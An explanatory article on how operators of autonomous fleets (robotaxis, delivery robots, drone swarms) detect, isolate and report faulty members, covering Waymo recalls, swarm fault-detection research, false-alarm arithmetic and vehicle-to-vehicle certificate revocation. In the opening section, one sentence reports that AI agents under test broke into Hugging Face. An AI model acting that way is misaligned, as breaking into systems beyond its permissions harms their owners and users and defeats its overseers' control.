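# Detecting, Isolating and Reporting Faulty Members of Autonomous Fleets

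## What a fleet is and what its operator owes when one member fails

An autonomous fleet is a group of autonomous machines or software agents that have the same operator and share software, data or infrastructure. Each vehicle, robot, drone or running AI agent in the group is a member. The operator is the organisation that runs the fleet and can stop it, whether it develops the fleet's software or buys it. When one member malfunctions and endangers people, the operator has to deal with that member and find out whether the others are about to do the same.

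Robotaxis are the most familiar example. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026. In May of that year, Waymo was already providing about 500,000 trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Other companies fly fleets of drones that carry parcels or inspect power lines, and warehouse operators run robots that move goods between shelves and packing stations. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, and a company that runs many copies of one agent also has a fleet. The members of such a fleet aren't tied to a physical location and can reach whatever their permissions and skill allow. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing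 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A fleet's operating domain is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds or tasks in which its operator may use it. The operator can shrink the domain without stopping the fleet, as Waymo did in May 2026 when it took its cars off freeways but left them running on city streets. A car that can no longer continue must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually stopped in a safe place. The terminology is still changing, and a draft amendment to a UN technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

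### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

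In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo described, for example, cars that might slow but not stop on detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. In engineers' terms, the fault is whatever in the software produces that response. It is dormant on a dry road. Water activates it and causes an error, which is the car's wrong plan to slow down and carry on. The failure occurs when the car drives into the water.

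An operator can still prevent harm after an error occurs if it acts before the error becomes a failure. Many errors never become failures because the system overwrites the faulty value or never needs it, so a clean record is weak evidence that a fleet has no fault. A failure in one system can also be a fault in another. Avižienis and colleagues count a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so when a car drives into a flood, its failure is a fault in the fleet. When a shared service such as a map server fails, that failure is an external fault for every member that relies on it.

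An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or, under some laws, came close to causing it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, but the company reported no resulting collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. These events were near misses in the ordinary sense, but they still contributed to a ban from California's freeways and a recall.

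### Individual faults and common faults

An individual fault, such as a cracked camera or a worn wheel motor, affects only one member. A common fault affects all or many members because they run the same software or rely on the same service. In the older engineering literature, Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between independent faults, which have different causes, and related faults, which have a common cause. They call failures that arise from similar errors common-mode failures.

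The distinction between hardware breakdowns and design flaws matters because they require different kinds of redundancy. A designer can protect against a hardware breakdown by installing several identical channels, on the assumption that physical parts break independently. Identical channels do not help against a reproducible design flaw, since each one contains it. Protecting against such a flaw requires separate designs that do the same job. A fleet is a large set of identical copies, so it has plenty of protection against a broken camera but lacks the protection that separate designs would give against a mistake in the code.

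Human drivers differ in training, attention and habit, so one who falls asleep at the wheel gives the police no reason to suspect the next thousand. Drivers do share some weaknesses, and a badly placed sign can mislead many of them, but each judges it separately, whereas copies of one program all make decisions in the same way. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that on 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between the cones closing freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered the lanes during active construction.

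The same filing shows that a count of failures can greatly understate how many cars have a defect. It gives dates in April and May for thirteen occasions when a car entered a construction zone, and mentions others without counting them. Those thirteen involved at most thirteen cars, about one in 300 of the 3,871 that Waymo recalled. Yet Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100 per cent, because the others had the same software and had just not encountered the same construction zones.

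A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average and still send seven cars into one set of roadworks, so such failures don't settle whether Waymo is right that its cars are much safer. Shared software also allows one correction to reach every car. Waymo began installing its remedy on 16 June and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,871 human drivers. But an update can spread a new fault across the fleet just as quickly as it removes an old one, and Avižienis and colleagues class maintenance as a form of development, open to the same mistakes.

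The larger a fleet is, the more vehicles a shared fault can affect. Since 2022 the EU has allowed fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year, which also limits how many cars a single flaw can affect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

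### An invented fleet of 1,000 delivery robots

This example and its numbers are invented. An operator runs 1,000 delivery robots, bought from a separate developer, on the pavements of one city. The robots all run the same software version, use one map service and keep a radio link to one control room. Each makes 20 deliveries a day, so the fleet makes 20,000.

Suppose one robot has a damaged camera and rolls off the kerb into traffic on one delivery in ten. At 20 deliveries a day, that robot fails twice a day on average. Now suppose every camera works, but the software misreads a certain layout of temporary barriers, and any robot that meets this layout rolls into traffic. If robots meet it on one delivery in 10,000, the fleet's 20,000 daily deliveries also produce two failures a day on average.

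The operator sees the same daily total in both cases. Withdrawing any robot that fails ends the problem on the first day if the cause is the damaged camera. If the cause is the software fault, it removes two robots and leaves 998 with the same flaw, so the expected number of failures the next day falls only from 2 to 1.996. After 30 days, the operator has withdrawn about 58 robots and still expects 1.88 failures a day.

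The distribution of failures across a fleet distinguishes a fault in one robot from a fault that many share. If two failures occur at random among 1,000 robots, the chance that both occur in the same robot is 1 in 1,000. Two matching failures in different robots are therefore a reason to suspect the software or the map service before inspecting the cameras. Real shared faults are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. When barriers go up on one street, every robot routed through it meets them the same morning.

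### The chain of duties

A sound response to a faulty member has seven steps: detect the fault, isolate the member, check the rest of the fleet, notify those in danger, report to an authority, investigate, and return to service. Several steps overlap in an emergency, but the order still matters because an operator can isolate a member only after noticing the fault, and should understand the fault before restarting.

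Responsibility for these steps is simplest where one company, such as Waymo, develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service. Elsewhere, the organisation that can stop the vehicles may not be the one that is legally responsible for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, now contains an annex on valet parking that makes the manufacturer alone responsible for compliance, whoever operates the feature. The annex also requires an operating manual that names the responsible persons, divides the tasks among them and includes strategies for unexpected incidents. For the invented fleet, such a manual would have to specify who may halt 1,000 robots at night.

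The operator watches the fleet hour by hour to detect faults before they cause a collision, and the developer must build in the sensors and logs this requires. Under the UN regulations that UN News (2026) described in June, manufacturers must also monitor and report how their automated vehicles perform after deployment. Self-diagnosis is not enough because, as O'Keeffe (2024) points out in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with an Artificial*, a faulty robot may be unable to identify its own fault. Comparing each robot with its neighbours helps detect individual faults, but it cannot easily catch a fault that affects most of them, because the faulty behaviour then looks normal.

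To **isolate** a member is to remove its ability to harm others by stopping it, cutting its communications or withdrawing its permissions. If a member acts through digital credentials, the operator or whoever issued them can revoke them. In practice, the operator bears this duty and depends on the developer for a working stop function. A partly failed member can do more damage than one that has failed completely. O'Keeffe cites findings that a partly failed robot can disrupt the whole swarm if it keeps its link to the others. Stopping a member can also be dangerous. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that around 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu halted at once in Wuhan, leaving some passengers in fast-moving traffic.

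After isolating a faulty member, the operator should check the rest of the fleet. Operators are most tempted to skip this step because the visible danger is gone, but those that skip it end up withdrawing robots two at a time. The check requires knowing which software each member runs and what that software does. Waymo could define the scope of its construction-zone recall from its own records, as it told NHTSA, because it owned every car that might be affected. In the invented fleet, the operator has the list of robots and the developer understands the code, so neither can do the check alone.

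**The operator has a duty to notify those in danger**, because it knows where its members are. The law covers this duty only in part. In a US vehicle recall, the manufacturer notifies owners, dealers and distributors. Waymo sent no such notices for its construction-zone recall because it owned all the cars. But the people most exposed to a robotaxi in a closed lane are the crew working there, and a letter to owners would not have reached them. Other operators of the same software also need a warning, or they will keep using it with a fault that someone else has already found.

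The law decides who must report an incident to an authority, and it may name the manufacturer, the operator or both. It usually also sets a deadline, counted from when they learn of the incident. Without reports, a regulator cannot see that two operators have the same problem or check an operator's judgement that a problem is small. Concealing an incident, or appearing to, can also harm an operator more than the incident itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding 'public trust'* (2023) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise halted its entire US driverless fleet in October 2023 after California suspended its permits. California suspended them over safety and over an allegation, which Cruise disputed, that the company had withheld video of a crash.

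To investigate a failure, the operator preserves the records and the developer looks for the cause. In serious cases, a public body makes its own inquiry. A fault is defined as a judged or supposed cause, so an investigation's conclusion may be wrong or incomplete. In its construction-zone filing, Waymo said its cars entered the zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise them as construction zones. Either fault could produce the same failure, so if both are present, repairing only one will not prevent a recurrence. Some faults are also very hard to reproduce because they depend on rare combinations of conditions.

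Grounding means taking a whole fleet, or all members of one type, out of service. The operator normally decides when to end it, unless a regulator has intervened, but deciding what evidence should be required is harder. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways in November 2026 until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, and Waymo's record that year supports doing so. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June with its construction-zone remedy. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October. Three occurred on a single day, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating domain to avoid such closures.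 An earlier software remedy is also in doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

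## How a faulty member is detected

An operator can learn of a fault from the member itself, from nearby members or from a central monitor of the whole fleet. Each source compares what a member does with what it ought to do. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) identifies this comparison in two otherwise very different methods, one using flashing lights and the other simulation. Methods differ mainly in where they get their standard of correct behaviour, and this largely determines which faults they miss.

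Most of the published experiments come from swarm robotics, the study of groups of simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. The robots are small and slow, and many exist only in simulation, so there is little reason to expect the same detection rates in a robotaxi fleet. The detection methods' blind spots apply more widely, because they depend on what a method compares and very little on the kind of robot.

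### The member's own diagnostics

Self-diagnosis uses data from inside one machine, such as sensor readings, motor commands and power use. Christensen (2008) reasoned that a hardware fault changes the flow of sensor data and the actions of the control program. For his doctoral thesis, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, he recorded real robots doing three tasks, both normally and after a fault, and trained software to tell the two apart. A single detector could learn to recognise several faults in a robot's sensors and moving parts.

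*Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023) uses a simpler test that can give a warning before anything fails. A motor clogged with dust draws more power before it slows down. Five simulated robots dug a tunnel and carried out the soil, and each stored its last 50 power readings (five seconds of data) for each kind of work. When the median reading passed a fixed threshold, the robot raised an alarm and drove out for maintenance. Each robot kept separate records for loaded and unloaded driving so that a heavy load wouldn't be mistaken for a worn motor. In ten runs of 15 minutes, with every part wearing at a random rate, nine robots ran out of power without the checks and none did with them. The checked swarm used almost twice as much power as one without wear, partly because worn parts draw more.

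In the same experiment, a robot's digging tool could wear out unnoticed because the robot recorded the tool's power use only while digging, which took up little of its time. O'Keeffe and Millard wanted to catch wear before it reached 0.3 on a scale that starts at 0 for a part in perfect condition, but for the digging tool the alarm typically came above 0.4. They suggest regularly testing parts that a robot seldom uses. The emergency brake on a delivery robot would be one such part.

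A robot also can't tell how far its own signal carries, so O'Keeffe and Millard's robots asked neighbours within two metres to confirm that they had received it. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) point out in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that a robot can't diagnose its own dead computer or power supply, because nothing is left running to report the failure. A hardware check will also pass a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one, since its cameras, motors and brakes may all be working properly.

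### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a short message that a member sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The receiver, which may be a control room or another member, restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the receiver treats the sender as failed. Because the receiver checks only whether messages arrive, this method can detect a dead computer, which self-diagnosis misses.

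Robots can also signal with light instead of radio. In *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (2009), Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo based their method on fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashed its lights and adjusted its rhythm to match its neighbours', and the others took a missing flash as a sign of failure. A working robot then gripped the failed one to simulate a repair. According to Tarapore and colleagues, methods of this kind were among the few that researchers had demonstrated on real robots by 2017, though only for robots that had failed completely.

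A shorter timeout detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. In the invented fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, each robot might send a heartbeat every second over a radio network that loses one message in 100 at random. If the control room raises an alarm at the first missing message, it gets 36,000 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three missing messages in a row cuts that to about 3.6 an hour, and waiting for five cuts it to about one every four months. But in five seconds a robot moving at walking pace covers about seven metres, enough to cross two lanes of traffic.

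Real networks lose messages in runs, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. A robot that spends 20 seconds in an underpass misses 20 heartbeats, and any shorter timeout will produce a false alarm every time a robot goes through. A 30-second timeout would prevent that, but a robot that failed on a crossing would go unnoticed for half a minute. Better radio coverage eases this tradeoff but can't eliminate it, because the receiver can't tell a late message from a failed robot until the message arrives.

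Heartbeats also take up communication capacity. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025) describes robots that detect a failed member by touch instead. Three working robots dug in a narrow tunnel where a fourth lay switched off across the path. Each kept a map of where it had touched walls and other robots, and old entries faded. Repeated contact with a robot at one spot suggested that a dead one lay there, and robots on their way out of the tunnel then tried to push it aside. The method shortened the group's recovery from a failure, but it infers a fault from an obstruction, so it could miss a faulty robot that keeps moving.

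### Partly failed members

A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it works, so a robot with a working radio and a broken motor keeps sending heartbeats. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, compared such robots with robots that had failed completely, in a group of ten small physical robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. A single robot couldn't sense the beacon's direction. The group drifted towards it only because robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, and this took at least five working robots.

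Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled robots and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each case. If a failed robot had not slowed the group at all, the average would have been 328 seconds. With one completely dead robot, which the others only had to steer around, it was 387 seconds. With one robot whose motors had failed but whose infrared signals still worked, it was 879 seconds, because the signals kept turning its neighbours back towards it. With two dead robots the average was 453 seconds. With two robots that had lost their motors but still signalled, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and even then it sometimes left up to three healthy robots behind.

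Times varied widely between runs, so the 59 seconds that a dead robot added could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 387 and 879 seconds. Bjerknes and Winfield also argued that larger swarms would fare worse because they have more robots to fail and take longer to get clear of each one. In their model, a swarm of 40 has only an even chance of working if each robot fails once in eight hours on average. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the timings because it extrapolates from experiments with ten robots.

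A broken delivery robot could keep accepting orders it can't deliver, or report to other robots that a blocked pavement is clear. It wouldn't hold others in place by attraction, because delivery robots don't flock. Detecting the fault requires monitoring what the robot does, which a heartbeat signal doesn't show.

### Observation by other members

Other members can watch a robot's position, speed and turns and compare them with what they expect, which can come from a model. In Millard's thesis, *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), each robot simulates its neighbours in an internal replica of the world, compares the predicted movements with the real ones, and treats any significant difference as a fault.

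Tarapore and colleagues object that such a method needs detailed knowledge of correct behaviour before deployment, so it breaks down when robots adapt to new conditions. Fleet members that all run the same software seem to avoid this problem because each already has a copy of the program it needs to simulate, but they would miss design mistakes in that program. If such a mistake makes a robot misread a barrier and roll into traffic, its behaviour will match the prediction exactly. A separately written model would be better at catching these mistakes.

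In behavioural outlier detection, robots flag a neighbour that behaves unlike the rest. Nobody has to define correct behaviour in advance, because the robots compare each neighbour with the rest of the group. Tarapore and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated robots that could sense each other only within one metre. Each robot described its neighbours by six yes-or-no features, such as whether the neighbour had moved and whether it had company within 15 centimetres, mostly judged over the last ten seconds. Neighbours pooled their descriptions by majority vote. Each robot then used a classifier modelled on the immune system to sort the behaviours into normal and abnormal, and the swarm needed more than five votes to settle a robot's status. The designer can adjust a setting to reduce false alarms, but this slows detection.

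O'Keeffe reports a later test of the method by Carminati and colleagues (2024), who disabled one robot in a swarm of 20. A score of 1 meant that a method caught every fault and raised no false alarms. Tarapore's method scored between 0.8 and 0.85 when motors failed, but it and two newer methods scored between 0.4 and 0.7 when a sensor failed completely. A robot that can't see others may still move much as they do, which would explain the lower scores. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen applied outlier detection to physical robots in 2019, but O'Keeffe and Millard class that work, like all other work in the field before their own, as a reaction to sudden faults in single robots.

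In practice, many faults develop slowly. O'Keeffe (2024) simulated swarms of up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors wore down at random, and gave each robot a running level of suspicion about its own behaviour. The robot cuts its recent record into five-second samples and updates the suspicion attached to each sample by a rule that, in simplified notation, is:

change in suspicion = S × (1 + k₁F) − k₂N − k₃

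S is how closely the sample matches the robot's own last 50 seconds, F is how closely it matches the nearest entry in a library of known faults, and N is the sum of the sample's matches with each neighbour's last 50 seconds. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the relative weights of these terms. Suspicion rises when a robot keeps repeating a behaviour and falls when its neighbours share that behaviour. When suspicion passes a threshold, the robot counts as faulty. The robot recalculates suspicion only every 50 seconds, which causes some delay in detection.

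With one worn robot among ten and no earlier faults in the library, the alarm was on for a median of 64 to 78 per cent of the time that the robot's motors were faulty, depending on the set of runs. With earlier faults in the library, this rose to between 79 and 86 per cent. For sensors, the figure was 93 to 100 per cent with a library built up over two rounds, but that version also raised many brief false alarms about healthy robots.

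Motor alarms came later than O'Keeffe wanted. On a scale where 1 is perfect condition, he aimed to detect wear at 0.75, because earlier repairs interrupted work too often and later ones let performance drop. The library version typically detected wear between 0.54 and 0.60. Most alarms still came in time, since the robots that became unable to drive back to base did so only at 0.3.

The library also helps with diagnosis. When a new fault resembles an old one, the robot assumes the same cause. In 87 per cent of the real faults it tried to diagnose, it correctly named the left motor, the right motor or both. This requires someone to have found the true cause of the earlier faults during repair. In a foraging task where every robot was wearing out, the method kept the swarm at 70 to 97 per cent of the performance possible with ideal detection. O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) concludes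 that this early recall lets a swarm work on its own for longer than waiting for faults to develop. All these results come from simulation, with wear speeded up so that it would show within 15 minutes.

### When most members share the fault

Outlier detection relies on most of the group being healthy. Suppose ten robots should travel at one metre per second, but a software fault halves the speed of seven of them. The typical speed is then half a metre per second, so the three healthy robots are flagged as outliers. If the operator withdraws them, only faulty robots remain in service.

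This happens through the term k₂N in O'Keeffe's rule. For motors in a swarm of ten, he set k₂ at 0.3, so each neighbour that behaves identically cancels 0.3 of the suspicion that a robot's own behaviour adds. With an empty library, four such neighbours are enough to stop suspicion from rising. The simulated robots wore at different rates and seldom behaved identically, so the method still worked with up to five of the ten wearing out. With six or more, versions with a library raised more false alarms about motors, and the number of real detections fell slightly. As in the speed example, O'Keeffe's explanation is that worn robots hide one another and a healthy robot in the minority really is an outlier.

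A fault that suddenly affects many robots at once is harder still to detect. In another test, O'Keeffe cut the condition of one to ten robots by a third at the same moment. When most of the swarm had worn motors, the method treated most of those robots as normal. He notes that this can be useful, because rough ground, for example, slows every robot and shouldn't trigger an alarm for each. But the method can't distinguish rough ground from a bad software update without information from outside the group about which behaviour is correct.

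A library of known faults supplies such a standard, and O'Keeffe found that it could catch some faults even when a majority had them. It can't include faults that nobody has seen before, and a new software version is likely to introduce these. Operators therefore also need some limits that don't depend on how the fleet behaves, such as a rule that no delivery robot may enter a carriageway outside a crossing. Connected vehicles can report neighbours that send implausible messages, but these reports also become unreliable if most of the reporting vehicles are wrong in the same way.

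### Central monitoring and intermittent faults

A central monitor receives positions, speeds, diagnostic codes, software versions and perhaps video from every member. It can compare a member with its planned route, its past behaviour and the rest of the fleet. If it finds a problem, it alerts a person or orders the member to stop. It can also connect events that no single member could, such as two robots rolling off the kerb at opposite ends of a city within an hour of each other.

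A central monitor relies only on the data that members send, and it can share their mistakes. If the control room checks positions against the same map that the robots use, and a street closure is missing from that map, a robot driving into the roadworks appears to be on course. The monitor is also a single point of failure. When its own network connection drops, it loses 1,000 heartbeats at once, and it needs a rule that treats this as one broken connection instead of reporting 1,000 dead robots.

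Central monitoring works best on intermittent faults, which come and go and which timeouts are worst at detecting. A GPS receiver may lose accuracy between tall buildings and recover a street later, leaving no trace for a mechanic to find. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) judge existing swarm methods too slow for such faults and propose a compromise between central and local monitoring in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*. Their simulated robots fly in formation behind a leader, and each takes its position data from one or two robots ahead of it. Before any fault occurs, every robot sets up backup routes to the leader. It then compares the data arriving by its normal route with data from the backups, using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are if there is a fault than if there isn't. If at least half the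 backup routes point to a fault, the robot switches to one of them. It switches back when the data settle, with a minimum wait to prevent repeated switching.

Oğuz and colleagues ran the method on 20 robots and compared it with a central benchmark, in which the leader collects every measurement and applies the best possible test. The method was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the benchmark when faults were very rare or radio noise was heavy. When one source of position data was faulty and had only a 1 per cent chance of error, the method caught about 22 per cent of the errors. It caught about 90 per cent when errors were very frequent. False alarms fell from about a third to below 10 per cent as faults became common. The method therefore works least well when faults are rare, as they usually are in a well-kept fleet.

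In a simulation with 200 robots and no protection, even a low rate of faults made nearly every robot lose its place in the formation within 25 seconds. With protection, nearly all of them kept their places until a 20-second burst of frequent faults, when the formation lost around half its robots. Each missed error moved a robot a little further off course permanently, so a large number of faults could still displace it despite a high detection rate. Oğuz and colleagues assume that the leader has no fault and that at least one route to it is sound. The equivalent assumption for a commercial fleet would be that the control room and the services it relies on are working, and a common fault may well make that false.

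### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the invented fleet has one fault per 10,000 robot-hours and a monitor checks all 1,000 robots every hour. The monitor catches 99 of every 100 faulty robots it checks (99 per cent sensitivity) and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 healthy robots. To keep the sum simple, assume each fault is present at just one check.

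The monitor makes 24,000 checks a day. About 2.4 of these are of faulty robots, and the monitor catches nearly all of them. The other 23,998 or so are of healthy robots, and one in 1,000 of those produces a false alarm, or about 24 a day. The operator therefore gets about 26 alarms a day, of which about 9 per cent are real. This happens even when the monitor meets its specification. Healthy robots outnumber faulty ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many more false alarms than real ones.

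Requiring two alarms before acting looks like a complete cure. If the two are independent, a healthy robot sets off both only once in a million checks, while a faulty robot still sets off both 98 per cent of the time. About 99 per cent of the double alarms are then real. But alarms are seldom independent, because whatever caused the first one is often still there for the second. A robot climbing a steep cobbled street draws as much power as one with a worn motor, and it will do so again at the next check if it is still on the hill. Suppose that one false alarm in ten repeats for a reason like this:

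| Rule for acting | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 2.38 | 24 | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 2.35 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Two alarms, with one false alarm in ten repeating | 2.35 | 2.4 | 50% |

A modest amount of shared error reduces the operator's confidence from near certainty to even odds. Adding observers may not help. In the method of Tarapore and colleagues, neighbours pool their descriptions of a robot before each classifies it, so their votes rest partly on the same evidence. One of the six features also uses data that the observed robot sends about its own turning, which may be wrong if the robot is faulty.

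A second alarm is most useful when it comes from different evidence, for instance when a robot's power use suggests a worn motor and a passing robot also sees it veering. Meanwhile, the first alarm can trigger a quick check, such as a remote worker looking through the robot's camera. Two dozen such checks a day are easy to staff, but stopping two dozen healthy robots in the street every day would create new dangers. The same calculation applies to software that monitors AI agents for harmful actions, since a fleet may take millions of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless.

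## How connected vehicles report and exclude a faulty member

Cars from many makers and owners can broadcast their position and speed to one another by radio, so that each can warn its driver about a vehicle hidden behind a bend. If one car starts sending false positions, the others need a way to stop trusting it, and no single operator can withdraw it. The US Department of Transportation funded the most detailed design, the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes it step by step.

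### Signed messages and changing pseudonyms

A connected car sends up to ten safety messages a second, each giving the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. It signs every message with a private key and supplies a certificate showing that the key belongs to an approved device. A receiver can check the signature to confirm that an approved device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. Without signatures, anyone with a suitable radio could fake messages from a nonexistent car braking hard just ahead.

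A valid signature doesn't mean that a message is true, because a car with a broken GPS receiver can still validly sign a wrong position. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, therefore defines a misbehaving device as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether through a fault or on purpose. The definition is in ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the current European standard for reporting such devices.

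Brecht and colleagues assumed that the messages would only warn drivers and never control a car. On that assumption, the main danger was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. A false message that made an automated car brake would be a more direct danger.

If each car used one permanent certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow the car from home to work. Cars therefore sign their messages with pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and change them often, for example every five minutes. Under the SCMS, each car has at least 20 certificates valid in any week and carries enough for one to three years. An earlier US trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, and a car on the road for an hour a day would have left more than 95 per cent of them unused.

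A compromised car that holds 20 valid certificates at once can pose as several cars, which is called a Sybil attack. Pseudonyms also make exclusion harder, because cars that distrust one pseudonym will trust the same car again when it switches to the next.

### From a suspicious message to a revoked certificate

The process starts with **local detection**, when a receiving car finds something wrong with a message. ETSI sorts the possible checks into five classes according to what the car compares the message with:

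- the message itself, which might give an impossible speed
- earlier messages from the same sender, which might have jumped 200 metres in a tenth of a second
- the car's knowledge of its surroundings, such as a map that shows a building at the reported position
- the car's own sensors, which might see an empty road there
- other types of message or other senders' messages, for example when two cars report the same position

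The last class resembles outlier detection in robot swarms and has the same weakness when most senders share a fault.

The receiving car may then send a **misbehaviour report**. In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a car reports its position three metres too far to the left, which sets off alerts in oncoming cars. Those cars store the suspicious messages and send them, with the certificates that signed them, to a central misbehaviour authority. Each reporter signs its report with its own pseudonym and encrypts it. ETSI requires the report to include the original message as evidence, so that the authority can check the accusation. In the SCMS, the report passes through a proxy that hides the reporter's network address, then a registration authority that shuffles it with other reports so that nobody can reconstruct the reporter's route.

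The misbehaviour authority analyses reports from many cars and picks out the pseudonyms to investigate further. Brecht and colleagues left the algorithms for this analysis to other projects and expected those algorithms to change as new kinds of misbehaviour appeared.

During the **investigation**, the misbehaviour authority finds out whether several suspicious pseudonyms belong to one device. It asks the body that issued the pseudonym certificates for their encrypted linkage data, then asks one of two linkage authorities whether the data point to the same device. The linkage authority can answer yes or no, so the misbehaviour authority can connect two pseudonyms without learning which car used them.

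If the investigation confirms the misbehaviour, **revocation** begins. The registration authority puts the device on an internal blocklist, which stops it from getting new certificates. The two linkage authorities each release a secret number, called a seed, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds on a certificate revocation list. Each linkage authority has computed a new seed for the device every week from the previous one:

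s(i) = H(authority's ID, s(i − 1))

H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate forwards and practically impossible to reverse. From the week's seed, each linkage authority derives one number for each of the car's certificates. The certificate issuer combines the two authorities' numbers, p₁ and p₂, into a linkage value that it writes into the certificate:

v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j)

Here j is the certificate's number within week i, and ⊕ combines the two numbers bit by bit so that neither one alone reveals the result. Once the seeds for week i are public, any car can calculate the linkage values of all the revoked device's certificates from that week on, and reject messages that carry those certificates. Nobody can work backwards to earlier weeks, so the device's past journeys stay private. One list entry of about 40 bytes can cover the 3,120 certificates a car would hold for three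 years at 20 a week.

### Which body learns what

| Body | What it knows | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which device requested certificates | The contents of the pseudonym certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which device received it, and which certificates belong together |
| Each linkage authority | Its own half of the linkage data | The other half, and so the finished linkage values |
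| Location proxy | The sender's network address | The encrypted contents |
| Misbehaviour authority | The reports, the answers to its queries and, after revocation, the seeds | The device's enrolment certificate and the reporter's network address |

The design divides these powers because any body that could link a car's pseudonyms on its own could also track the driver. At least two bodies would have to collude to do that, and Brecht and colleagues require separate organisations to run those bodies. For instance, one organisation may not run both linkage authorities, or both issue certificates and handle the requests for them.

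Dividing the duties also restrains the misbehaviour authority, which can't revoke a car without help from the certificate issuer, the registration authority and both linkage authorities. An intruder who could revoke cars at will could disable the whole system. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the other bodies accept only signed requests, limit how many they answer and keep logs for regular audits.

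The privacy argument is weaker for a robotaxi company because it already tracks all its cars, but outsiders could still use the broadcasts to follow a passenger. The SCMS design allows a separate authority to issue the revocation list for a particular fleet. That authority could respond faster to a common fault, but if the operator controlled it, the operator would be deciding whether to revoke its own cars' certificates.

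### How long a known offender stays trusted

*A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (Tesei, Lattuca and colleagues, 2020) defines the vulnerability window as the time during which other vehicles still trust a recognised offender. The total delay is longer because it includes the time before anyone recognises the offender. ETSI describes reporting as "not a real time process", and a car may hold its report until it reaches a wireless hotspot, a charging station or a garage. A car that detects false messages could ignore them immediately, but ETSI's standard doesn't cover that local reaction.

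After the decision, the revocation list still has to reach every car. Brecht and colleagues suggest that a few cars collect it from roadside radio units and pass it on to others as they drive. They cite a simulation in which one roadside unit supplied the Zurich area this way within a few hours. During that time, an offending car that sends ten messages a second would send 36,000 an hour.

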